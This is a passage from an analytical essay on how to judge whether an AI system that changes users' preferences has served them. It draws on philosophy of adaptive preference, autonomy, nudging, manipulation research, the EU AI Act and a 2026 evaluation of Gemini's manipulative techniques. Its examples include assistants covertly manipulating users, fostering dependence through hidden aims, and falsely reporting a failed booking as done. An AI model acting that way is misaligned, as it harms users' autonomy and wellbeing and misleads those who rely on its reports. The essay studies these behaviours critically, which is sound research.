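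The Alignment Research Center's proposal, as the commenter tentatively explained it, would average over many possible future versions of a person. If both orders get equal weight, the shifts toward cats and dogs cancel out. But suppose one powerful experience would shift her by 1 toward cats and no experience would shift her toward dogs. The average shift then depends on how much weight goes to futures with that experience. It is ½ if futures with and without the experience get equal weight. Someone still has to choose the weights, and reflection can't settle them without a further choice about whose reflection to use.

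Giving an imagined person so much authority is also risky. Byrnes asks whether such a system would accept correction from the people it serves now. An assistant that was confident it knew what Alice would want on reflection might ignore her when she told it to stop.

### Conduct that every state of mind accepts

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, avoids having to choose one state of mind. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person in state of mind θ would expect to give policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

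EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

A state of mind is reachable if some policy could bring the person into it. The system may influence the person as long as no reachable version of them would rather it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is at least as good according to every state of mind and better according to at least one.

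The following scores are invented. Alice can be health-minded or relaxed, and the assistant has three policies.

| Policy | Health-minded Alice | Relaxed Alice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 | Passes by definition |
| Suggest healthy meals she would enjoy | 7 | 5 | Passes |
| Soothe her worries | 2 | 12 | Fails |

Soothing has the highest total, 14 compared with 12 for the suggestions, but it fails the test because the health-minded Alice gives it 2 and would give inaction 4. Both Alices prefer the suggestions to inaction, so Pareto efficiency rules out doing nothing, and the assistant should suggest meals. The test never compares one Alice's points with the other's. Multiplying all of the relaxed Alice's scores by 100 therefore wouldn't change the result, but it could reverse the result under any standard that adds up the scores of different selves.

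Now suppose that the relaxed Alice finds the suggestions irritating and gives them 3 instead of 5. They fall short by one point, which leaves only inaction, even though the health-minded Alice would have gained three points. A loss in any reachable state of mind rules an option out, however small the loss and however unlikely the state. The reachable states include those the system could produce only by brainwashing, so a more persuasive system may have to avoid losses in more states.

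Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings, and they point out that inaction always passes the test. But Pareto efficiency excludes inaction whenever something better passes, so how conservative ParetoUD is depends on how often a person's possible selves disagree about everything useful the system could do. Such disagreement seems likely for an assistant that can change people in many directions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if nothing except inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

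ParetoUD can also permit too much. In the water example, it allows the assistant to make the man anxious so that he drinks two units, a result that Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess. The reason seems to be that, in each state of mind, the man applies his current level of anxiety to both options. When he is anxious, he counts his anxiety against inaction as well as against the intervention, so it cancels out and he still prefers drinking two units to drinking one. But his daily rating falls from −1 to −5, and he might well have wanted not to become anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no explicit way to express a preference about moving from one state of mind to another.

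### What the comparison proves

The table lists what to do under four of the standards in examples from Carroll and colleagues. It leaves out the privileged standard, where the answer depends on which state of mind someone has chosen to trust.

| Standard | Derek | Clickbait | Water | Diana, when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial wishes | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait | Make him anxious | Leave her alone |
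| Wishes under the no-AI baseline | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait | Make him anxious | Leave her alone |
| Present wishes, influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Make him anxious | Leave her alone |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight of their standards either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious. Simple invented cases can support this conclusion, because one counterexample is enough to show that a standard doesn't always work, but they can't show how often a standard would fail in practice. Deciding what counts as a failure also requires moral judgment, and the researchers say readers may reject some of their judgments. For example, someone who puts ambition above happiness may think the assistant should help Derek become a poet.

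Carroll and colleagues test eight of many possible standards, so their comparison is not an impossibility theorem. To prove one, researchers would have to state conditions that any acceptable standard must meet and show that no standard can meet them all, as the economist Kenneth Arrow did for voting rules. Carroll and colleagues also prove that developers can turn any standard that scores whole histories into an ordinary training objective, so there is no mathematical barrier to writing down a better one. The argument from Bob and Diana is more general, because it covers every rule that depends only on the model's structure. But it relies on people's judgments about the two cases and on the model omitting what distinguishes them.

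The comparison shows that better data about people would not be enough to settle which standard to use. The standards disagree even when the system is assumed to know all of a person's possible states of mind, how the person would rate every outcome in each state, and how it could move the person between them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes should count.

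A checker won't always have to choose a standard, because the standards sometimes agree. If an assistant claims to have booked a ticket when the booking failed, that is a failure by the user's initial wishes, their wishes under the no-AI baseline and their wishes on reflection. When the standards disagree, as they do about Derek, the checker should report which standard they used and why.

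## Deciding whether approval given after the change counts

A checker may decide to judge the soothing assistant by Alice's earlier wishes, but her present approval is sincere. Ignoring it would be high-handed, because people do change for the better and are often the first to notice. Philosophers debated this kind of approval long before chatbots existed, mostly in cases where people had become content by adapting to their circumstances.

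### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and no longer wants them. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fox as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He was criticizing utilitarians who measure how well people are doing by whether they get what they want. They would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them. In the title chapter, *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), Elster asks why people's wants should decide what is just if the outcome may have produced those wants.

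The philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to the new edition of Elster's book, finds two objections to utilitarianism here. One is that the fox would have done better with the grapes, however well he coped without them. The other is that if wants adapt without limit, anything we do will satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy people's wants no longer favors one action over another. The second objection applies directly to an AI system that is good at changing what people want.

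Elster thought that fitting one's wants to one's situation can be compatible with autonomy. A Stoic or a Buddhist, for example, may see that some things are out of reach and deliberately train herself not to want them, which Elster called character planning. The Stoic's change follows from a preference about what her preferences should be, whereas the fox's comes from a drive he is unaware of. Elster also thought character planning has limits, because some states, such as being natural or spontaneous, cannot be achieved by trying.

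Elster's criterion gives an odd result for someone who has recovered well from a loss. Suppose a runner ruins her knee. Two years later she coaches a children's team, enjoys it as much as she ever enjoyed racing, and rarely thinks about running. What she wanted changed gradually and without her intending it, while she was busy with other things, so by Elster's criterion her contentment looks like the fox's. Yet few people would say that her happiness doesn't count.

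Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster was wrong to focus on whether a preference formed without the person noticing. We acquire most of our preferences that way, including the wish to eat or sleep, and nobody thinks our autonomy suffers. Colburn instead asks whether the explanation of a preference can be true only while it is hidden from the person. The fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he admits that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them. Ruth can admit that she took up coaching because she could no longer run, and still love coaching for reasons she can list. If she had instead convinced herself that racing was always a waste of time, the same admission might be harder for her to accept.

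This suggests that a checker could tell people how their preferences arose and see whether they still approve. The results would need careful interpretation, though. In an example Colburn takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes images of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience wants ice cream. When the manager confesses, some people still want it. They may have found good reasons of their own, or they may be making up reasons for a desire that the images caused. Likewise, if Alice learns what her assistant did and doesn't mind, she still approves, but she is judging by the standard the assistant gave her.

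### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum came to the subject through poverty and the position of women. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that they are concerned with people who are more content than their objective circumstances warrant. This is broader than Elster's definition because it includes people who never lost a wish. Someone poor since birth may never have wanted more, so nobody can compare her present wishes with earlier, better ones.

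One of Sen's examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widowers complained of poor or indifferent health far more often than widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Nussbaum describes an Indian woman called Vasanti, who put up with a violent husband for years because she thought such treatment, though painful, was part of a woman's lot. Both writers conclude that we should judge people's lives by their capabilities, or what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum offers a list of ten, including bodily health, practical reason and play. Sen prefers to leave the choice of capabilities to public debate.

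This approach can seem paternalistic, because it lets a philosopher with a list tell a contented woman that she is badly off, whatever she thinks herself. Nussbaum replies that the list contains opportunities, which people may decline to use. Someone who has enough food can still fast, for example. This protects people from having a way of life forced on them, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still has to decide which opportunities matter enough to list.

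Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women's empowerment in poor countries, answers the charge differently, by denying that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy. A woman who gives the best food to her husband and sons may have calculated, correctly, that her security depends on their goodwill. For Khader, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if conditions improved. Such a suspicion is a reason to talk with the woman and improve her options, but it doesn't justify overruling her.

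Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more broadly, arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. People commonly come to like the food they grew up with and the careers open to them. A preference normally gives a person some reason to act on it, even if other reasons outweigh it. Bruckner separates good cases from bad by the person's own appraisal, so a preference that she endorses on reflection is worth pursuing. He concedes that not all reflection is good enough and that requiring full information would be too demanding.

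Bruckner's criterion handles Ruth's case better than Elster's does, but it relies on the person's own judgment, which the system may have changed in a case like Alice's. Khader's approach lets a checker observe what the person does when an option that was out of reach becomes available. If a user says she is happy to confide only in a chatbot, a checker could find out what she does when she has an easy way to see friends again. Her contentment would count for more if she stayed with the chatbot. This evidence would still be imperfect, because habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. The test also can't be used in Ruth's case, because no one can restore her knee.

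The capability approach can settle part of Alice's case. Bodily health is on Nussbaum's list of fundamental opportunities, so a checker could conclude, without deciding whether to believe the earlier or later Alice, that the soothing assistant left her worse off in that respect. The approach is much less useful for preferences that don't affect anything so basic, and no such list can determine whether Derek should want to be a poet.

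### Approving of one's own wants

Perhaps a checker could ask whether people approve of wanting what they want. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that meta-preferences, or desires about one's own desires, set persons apart from other creatures. One addict takes a drug but wishes he didn't want it, while another is glad to want it. Both act on the same craving, but only the second identifies with it. Gerald Dworkin later built a theory of autonomy on this idea, in which people are autonomous when they can reflect on their immediate wishes and either accept them or try to change them in light of their higher-order preferences.

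By this measure, an Alice who gives in to fast food and hates herself for it would differ importantly from an Alice who is at peace with her appetite. But influence can shape the higher-order desire too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman raised to believe that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. Friedman thought the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her wish to leave the dishes and revised her desire to be obedient. That higher-order desire looks like the product of her upbringing, so its endorsement can't show that her other wishes are her own. Asking whether she approves of wanting to be obedient raises the same problem, because her upbringing could have shaped that approval too.

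Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He held that if someone wholeheartedly identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how she came to do so. He was mainly concerned with whether people act freely and are responsible for what they do. Even if he was right about that, a checker has to decide whether the assistant did what Alice asked. The assistant can fail to do so even if Alice is fully responsible for ordering a burger.

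John Christman added a historical requirement. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, unimpaired and free of self-deception. This requirement handles Friedman's case better than Frankfurt's account does. If the obedient wife would be angry to learn how her upbringing produced her wish to obey, that wish isn't autonomous, however strongly she endorses it now.

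The historical test fails, however, if the same process also changed what she would object to. Suppose Alice used to resent anyone who tried to manage her moods. While the assistant soothes her worries about food, it also persuades her that it doesn't matter where a good feeling comes from. She then reads a complete and accurate account of what it did. She reasons clearly, without deceiving herself, and doesn't object. Christman's safeguards rule out hypnosis, drugs and anything else that damages her ability to reflect, but the assistant left that ability intact and changed the values she applies when she reflects. To exclude this case, Christman would need to say which changes in people's views about influence are legitimate, but the test was supposed to determine which changes are legitimate.

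One of Alfred Mele's cases of implanted values makes the difficulty clearer. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value doing so. Beth is just as gifted but more easygoing. Their dean wants more output from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she reflects, endorses her new life as fully as Ann endorses hers. Nothing in their present states of mind distinguishes them. Mele still judges that only Ann's values are autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

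The usual objection to Mele is that parents also instill values in children who are too young to assess them. A defender can answer that a child has no settled values to override and can revise what she learned as she grows up, whereas the dean erased an adult's values. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how easily people can give up their early values. Mele's verdict rests on what the brainwashers did to Beth, not on her approval, so a checker who follows him has to examine the influence itself.

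### Whether later approval is evidence

Approval might be evidence that someone was well served, even if it can't settle the question. Governments and companies rely on such evidence when they nudge people, which means steering their choices with a reminder, a warning or a default option without removing any alternatives. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein said the aim was to make people better off as judged by themselves. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends this criterion but acknowledges that it doesn't always give a single answer.

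The easy cases involve people who already know what they want. Edna, a professor, means to join her university's retirement plan but never gets around to it, and she is glad when the university enrolls her automatically. Ted wants to stop smoking but fails, then quits when graphic pictures appear on cigarette packets. Both wanted the result before they were nudged, so the nudge didn't create the standard by which they later approve of it.

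Other people have no firm preference to begin with. Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap Bronze health plan and likes it, but she would have liked the expensive Gold plan just as much if that had been the default. Thomas is unsure whether to have a risky operation and will follow his doctor's advice, whether the doctor stresses the danger of having it or the danger of refusing it. Sunstein accepts that in these cases approval can't show which nudge is better, and that someone has to assess directly how well off each would leave the person. He still thinks the criterion is useful because it rules out nudges that people dislike afterward.

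The economist Robert Sugden replied that even this assumes too much, because Sunstein writes as though the nudge replaces an old preference with a new, settled one. If Thomas's opinion depends on how someone describes the operation to him, it may change again. Shortly before surgery, he might read a medical website that stresses the other risk and wish he had decided differently. Because his judgment varies with the context, we can't use it to decide which context he should choose in. Sugden concludes that Sunstein would need to assume some stable preference beneath the varying answers, and he doubts that psychology supports this.

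Later approval is harder to use as evidence when the change is large. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent. Jane Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015) quotes Paul's distinction between two effects of an experience. It can teach someone what she couldn't have learned in any other way, and it can change her core preferences. A new mother's opinion should carry more weight because she knows more about motherhood than she did, but she may also be judging by values that motherhood gave her. Paul and Sunstein's *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) concludes that in such choices people may be happy whichever way they decide, so their own judgment doesn't determine which decision was better.

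Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, uses this to object to Thaler and Sunstein. Suppose someone prefers to remain childless, and the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad he adopted. The nudge passes their test, although the government led him to a goal he didn't have, knowing he would come to share it.

Pettigrew compares the test to a way of reasoning that Harman (2009) analyzed in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. In his version of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she does conceive now, she will love that particular child and won't wish she had had another, so she will be glad she didn't wait. But that is a bad reason to conceive now. Her gladness is reasonable, which shows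 that later approval can mislead even when the person giving it has made no mistake.

### A likelihood ratio for approval

Deborah will be glad whether or not conceiving now was a good decision, so her gladness tells us nothing about whether it was. A little probability theory makes this exact. Let G mean that a change was good for someone, B that it was not, and A that she approves of it afterward. By Bayes' rule,

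P(G | A) / P(B | A) = [P(G) / P(B)] × [P(A | G) / P(A | B)]

The left side gives the odds that the change was good once the checker knows she approves. The first bracket gives the odds before the checker learned this. The second bracket, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that she approves after a good change divided by the probability that she approves after a bad one. If she is equally likely to approve either way, the ratio is 1 and her approval doesn't change the odds.

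In the following invented cases, the checker starts out thinking that the change is as likely to have been good as not.

| Approval rate after good changes | Approval rate after bad changes | Likelihood ratio | Chance it was good, if she approves | Chance it was good, if she disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 76% | 7% |

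The approval rate after good changes is 95% in every row, so a high rate alone doesn't make approval informative. In the middle row, approval barely affects the chance that the change was good, but disapproval still lowers it from 50% to 33%. If influence makes most people content, a checker can learn more from the few complaints than from the widespread approval. Repeated approval from the same person adds little, because a single change in her standard may explain all of it.

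A checker usually can't measure these rates directly, because it would have to know which changes were good. But an experiment on people like Mary could put a limit on the ratio without that knowledge. Suppose an insurer assigns customers to Bronze or Gold at random, one of the plans is better for each customer, and 90% later approve of the plan they got. About half of them got the better plan, so the 90% is the average of the approval rates in the two halves. Even if everyone with the better plan approved, 80% of those with the worse plan must have approved too. The ratio is then at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a customer's approval can raise the probability that they got the better plan from 50% to at most 56%.

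The same reasoning applies to testimony from people who have already changed. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire, whose friends have all become vampires and recommend it. Their enthusiasm would be good evidence only if vampires who had made a mistake were likely to say so. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can rationally rely on others' testimony about the value of pregnancy and parenthood. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. If that is the difficulty, narrower questions should help, because a mother who would never wish her son away may still describe her sleep, friendships and work accurately.

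### Creating a wish in order to satisfy it

Apart from the difficulty of finding out whether a change was good for someone, people dispute whether giving a person a new wish and then granting it does her any good. On a common definition, given in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a preference is satisfied if what the person prefers is the case, even if she doesn't know about it or feel anything.

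The philosopher Christoph Fehige thinks that giving someone a wish and then satisfying it achieves nothing. In his example, we paint a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. She now has one more satisfied wish, yet we seem to have done her no good. Fehige concludes that a satisfied wish is no better than no wish at all, and that a frustrated wish is worse, a position called antifrustrationism.

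Suppose an app gives a user ten new cravings of equal strength and satisfies nine. Someone who adds up satisfied cravings and subtracts frustrated ones would give the app a score of 8. Fehige would give it −1, because the user now has a frustration she didn't have before. Even if the app satisfied all ten, he would give it only zero.

People who think that creating a wish and satisfying it can be good will point to education. A teacher who gives a bored child a love of music creates a wish and helps satisfy it, and hardly anyone thinks this achieves nothing. Fehige's defenders can reply that the value lies in the child's enjoyment, or in wishes she already had, such as the wish not to be bored. A more serious objection is that if satisfied wishes add nothing to a life and frustrated ones make it worse, then a wonderful life with one small disappointment is worse for the person than never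 having existed. Fehige accepted this implication, but many philosophers treat it as a reason to reject his view.

Parfit suggested a position between these two. He imagined someone offering to addict you to a drug. You would wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for it, neither pleasant nor painful in itself, and you would always have enough of the drug to satisfy that desire. If satisfied desires simply added up, you should accept. Most people would refuse, because they prefer a whole life without the addiction, however many satisfied desires the addiction would add. The same people might well choose a life with a love of music in it. Asking which whole life people prefer therefore distinguishes the drug from the music lessons, which neither Fehige's rule nor simple addition can do alone. But a system that can change people's particular desires may also be able to change what kind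 of life they prefer.

Antifrustrationism also solves only half of the problem, because it gives a system no credit for creating a wish but can still reward the system for removing one. The fox's frustration ends when he stops wanting the grapes, and Alice's ends when she stops caring about her diet. A defender could answer that Alice's original wish was for the assistant to refuse her later requests, so it remains frustrated even after she has lost it. This preserves the verdict on the soothing assistant, but it gives authority to past wishes and so brings back the danger of lock-in.

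### When later approval deserves weight

Later approval has its best support when the person already wanted the change before the system could influence her. Ted wanted to stop smoking and is glad that he stopped. His approval can count even if he couldn't observe the method. Colburn mentions someone who fails to change by open means and turns to an expert in covert ones, as a smoker might go to a hypnotist. Agreement before and after is not a complete test of legitimacy, and Pettigrew rejects it as one. The earlier wish also calls for caution because, as Sebo and Paul (2021) say in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, people can't fully anticipate how transformative experiences will change what they care about. Still, a checker learns more from agreement before and after than from later approval alone.

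How the checker learned of the earlier wish also matters. A gambler who locks herself out of her betting account has given better evidence of what she wants than one who agrees with a survey. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden objected that the question was very easy to say yes to, and that its opening words, "Many people believe," were themselves a nudge. He would rather see how many people use tools that openly restrict them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users let them lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts each week.

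Later approval also counts for more when it rests on reasons that the person could have checked before the change. Sunstein describes a man, Jonathan, who enjoyed talking on the phone while driving until a series of vivid warnings put him off. Now he can't imagine why anyone does it. He can defend the change by pointing to the danger, and the old Jonathan could have looked up the accident figures. If he could say only that he now feels differently, his approval would be much weaker evidence.

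Given Sugden's point about Thomas, the checker has reason to ask more than once, describing the risks in different ways and at times when the system isn't involved. Approval that appears only under the system's own framing is weak evidence. Pettigrew points out that someone can be glad of her choice and still object to having been nudged into it, so the checker should ask about both the choice and the nudge.

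Approval deserves little weight when the person could hardly have responded otherwise, as with Mary's default plan or Deborah's love for her child. It also deserves little weight when the person has lost the alternative and can't find out whether she would still want it, or when the system has changed her views about influence as well as about the result. In these situations, a complaint deserves more attention than praise. If Alice still says she wishes the assistant had kept to her diet, she is objecting despite the months it spent soothing her.

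## Telling legitimate persuasion from corruption of the standard

In Mele's story of the dean and the brainwashers, only the way Beth acquired her values shows that they are not her own. A checker who can't rely on a person's approval likewise has to examine how the system influenced that person. Much influence is harmless, and some of the best, such as teaching and medical advice, changes what people want. A system corrupts the reference standard when it changes how a person judges, using means that keep her from properly assessing the change. Philosophers have been trying to specify those means since the late 1970s, mostly by defining manipulation.

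Robert Noggle reviews accounts of manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised March 2026). Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Others think that it tricks her into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason, or that it puts pressure on her short of coercion. Each account misses clear cases, since nagging is neither hidden nor deceptive and misdirection puts no pressure on anyone. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both deception and playing on a supposed weakness, but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle answers that both induce mistakes, because pressure gets people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation can't be strictly defined and that influence can only be more or less like the clearest cases.

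Carroll, Chan and colleagues brought this debate to AI in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which describes four dimensions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. Because the definition says "as if", someone applying it doesn't have to show that the system has a mind. The definition doesn't require harm, so a system can manipulate someone for her own good.

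Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied work people can often do without an agreed definition of manipulation. They can identify what makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether that is a problem. A checker can do the same with eight tests, none of which is enough alone.

### Truthfulness and openness

Truthfulness is the easiest criterion to check. Someone who acts on a false belief can't weigh her real options, so her approval is weak evidence that the system served her well. This test correctly rules out the chatbot's claim to have booked a ticket when the booking had failed. But an assistant could pass it and still steer Alice by accurately describing every study in which dieters regained weight and leaving out the rest. A false statement also isn't always manipulation, since an assistant may be honestly mistaken about cholesterol.

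Openness about aim and method matters because someone who knows that another party is trying to influence her can take that into account. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this definition. A user tells a chatbot that she feels alone and has no one to talk to. The chatbot, which has a hidden aim of making users dependent, offers to be the one place she comes to. She would probably take the offer differently if she knew the aim.

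Nagging and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples to the secrecy view, because their targets usually know what is going on. Defenders of the view reply that people who notice the pressure still make their own decision, even if for bad reasons. On this view, friends who parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink are only tempting her, but they are manipulating her if they secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, even though she agrees that she ought to drink less. The view is consistent, but a checker needs to look for more than secrecy. A companion app that begs its user not to log off hides nothing, yet her decision to stay is still weak evidence that the app serves her well.

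It is also unclear how much a system has to disclose. Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. A reasonable answer is that people should be able to work out roughly why the warnings are there and how they work, which most smokers can. Alan Strudler describes manipulation as influence that succeeds only because the person is unaware of how it works. A developer could test for this by telling a random half of users what the system is trying to do and how. If the system's influence disappears in that half, it depended on concealment.

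### Reasoning and weakness

If someone is persuaded by evidence she has examined, her new opinion reflects her own judgment. Subliminal advertising would fail this test if it worked as well as people imagine, because it gives the viewer nothing to assess. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs are a harder case. A smoker may learn nothing new from them, yet few people would call them manipulative. A checker could accept appeals to emotions that fit the situation, such as fear of a real danger, but deciding which emotions fit is close to the original question.

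Manipulators can also make use of a person's reasoning. Iago, for example, gives Othello misleading grounds to suspect his wife and lets him draw the conclusion. Massimo Renzo describes manipulation as exploiting people's ability to act on reasons to make them do it badly. AI assistants can produce fluent arguments for almost anything, so a transcript full of reasons doesn't show that the assistant treated the user fairly.

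Exploiting a weakness is objectionable because the influence then works whether or not the person has a good reason to go along with it. The therapy chatbot that singled out gullible users is a clear case. But exploiting a weakness is not always objectionable. When Edna's university automatically enrolled her in the retirement plan she kept meaning to join, it exploited her inertia to carry out her own intention.

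Designers sometimes say they can't avoid using such weaknesses. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the choice can sway the patient. The encyclopedia article compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. That doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. A checker can therefore ask whether the developer chose a wording because patients understood it best or because it won the most approval.

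### Consent and the ability to reverse the change

A person who asks for an influence in advance, like the smoker who goes to a hypnotist, makes it part of her own plans. Consent also explains part of what was wrong with the soothing assistant, because Alice had asked it to resist her later requests.

Consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence to be legitimate. Nobody has to agree beforehand to be told that the building is on fire. Medical ethicists also widely hold that manipulation can invalidate consent, so a system that manipulates a user into welcoming its influence can't then cite her agreement. Broad terms of service are weak evidence of consent too, because a user who accepts "personalized support" hasn't agreed to lose interest in her friends.

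In her 2023 essays on the value change problem, Nora Ammann connects the legitimacy of a change to whether the process leaves a person able to determine her own values. This view explains why it matters whether the person can go back to her earlier values. A group that cuts a new member off from everyone who might disagree with it has taken away her means of noticing a mistake, so her change of values is suspect even if every argument she heard was sincere.

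Yet many good changes are hard to reverse. Someone who has learned to read can't go back to seeing text as meaningless marks, while a salesman's pressure may wear off by the evening. What matters is whether the person can still question her new preference and act on her doubts. A checker can test this directly by finding out whether she still meets people who disagree, whether leaving would be hard for her, and whether the system changes its behavior when she says she has doubts.

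### Opposite conclusions and the system's gain

Some methods persuade people equally well whether or not the conclusion is correct. A checker can express this as a likelihood ratio, like the one for later approval. If C means that the conclusion is correct and S that the person comes to accept it, the ratio is

P(S | C) / P(S | not C)

Suppose that arguments with checkable evidence convince 60% of people when the conclusion is correct and 20% when it is not. People are then three times as likely to be convinced when the conclusion is correct, so their agreement is some evidence for it. If flattery convinces 50% of people whether or not the conclusion is correct, their agreement is no evidence at all. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation is similar. He thinks manipulators are careless because they choose a method without regard to whether it shows the other person any real reasons.

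This test is particularly useful for AI systems, because a developer can instruct the same model to argue for opposite conclusions and compare the results. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, talking to a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, apparently a success for honest argument. Shen and colleagues also cite a January 2026 paper by Costello and others. According to its title, language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. A conversation with a model therefore doesn't reliably lead people to the truth, and a checker has to find out what the model was told to do and what evidence it used.

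The test is hard to apply when there is no correct conclusion. A gifted teacher could interest a child in chess as easily as in mathematics, and neither choice would be a mistake.

A system or owner that gains from changing a person's preferences has a reason to ignore that person's interests, so it is worth checking who gains. The gain counts heavily against a companion app that earns more when lonely people stay longer. But an honest surgeon also earns money from an operation the patient needs, and someone with nothing to gain may still manipulate people for what he believes is their own good. A gain is therefore a reason to examine the influence more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the influence is legitimate.

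An influence can be morally justified and still corrupt the standard used to judge it, so a checker also has to assess these separately. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say he did the right thing overall, though an honest way of helping her would have been better. But if he did it by changing how she judges her own life, her later gratitude isn't independent evidence that he served her well.

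### Where current rules draw the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, combines several of these tests. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The distortion must come from appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate provision covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

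The ban is narrow because it applies only when all these conditions are met. The phrase about decisions people would not otherwise have made also relies on something like the no-AI baseline, and it is hard to find out what they would have done. An assistant that slightly worsens the diets of a million contented users might escape the ban because no single decision does significant harm.

The companies' rules place fewer conditions on what counts as legitimate persuasion. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people through evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a sign that something has gone wrong.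 OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes concealing relevant facts and emphasizing facts selectively, so the rule covers the assistant that tells Alice only about the failed diets.

Neither document requires proof of significant harm, so both are stricter than the Act about technique. But they describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a checker still has to find out whether the models do. They also leave room for reasonable disagreement in hard cases, such as whether the assistant that soothed Alice had an agenda of its own.

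### Counting techniques and measuring change

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) try to measure manipulation directly. They define it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish the harm of the process, which occurs even if the attempt fails, from the harm of the outcome. They therefore tested Gemini 3 Pro separately for how often it used manipulative techniques and how much people changed.

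The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and concerned public policy, investments or health supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third read one-sided information cards. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in a particular direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other half, they didn't mention such techniques and told it not to deceive or invent facts. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The organizations, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers told participants at the end.

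A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the tested model's responses when that model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Every version of the tested model had a hidden goal, so 8.8% is not an estimate of how often it manipulates people in ordinary use.

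The effect on people did not follow the same pattern.

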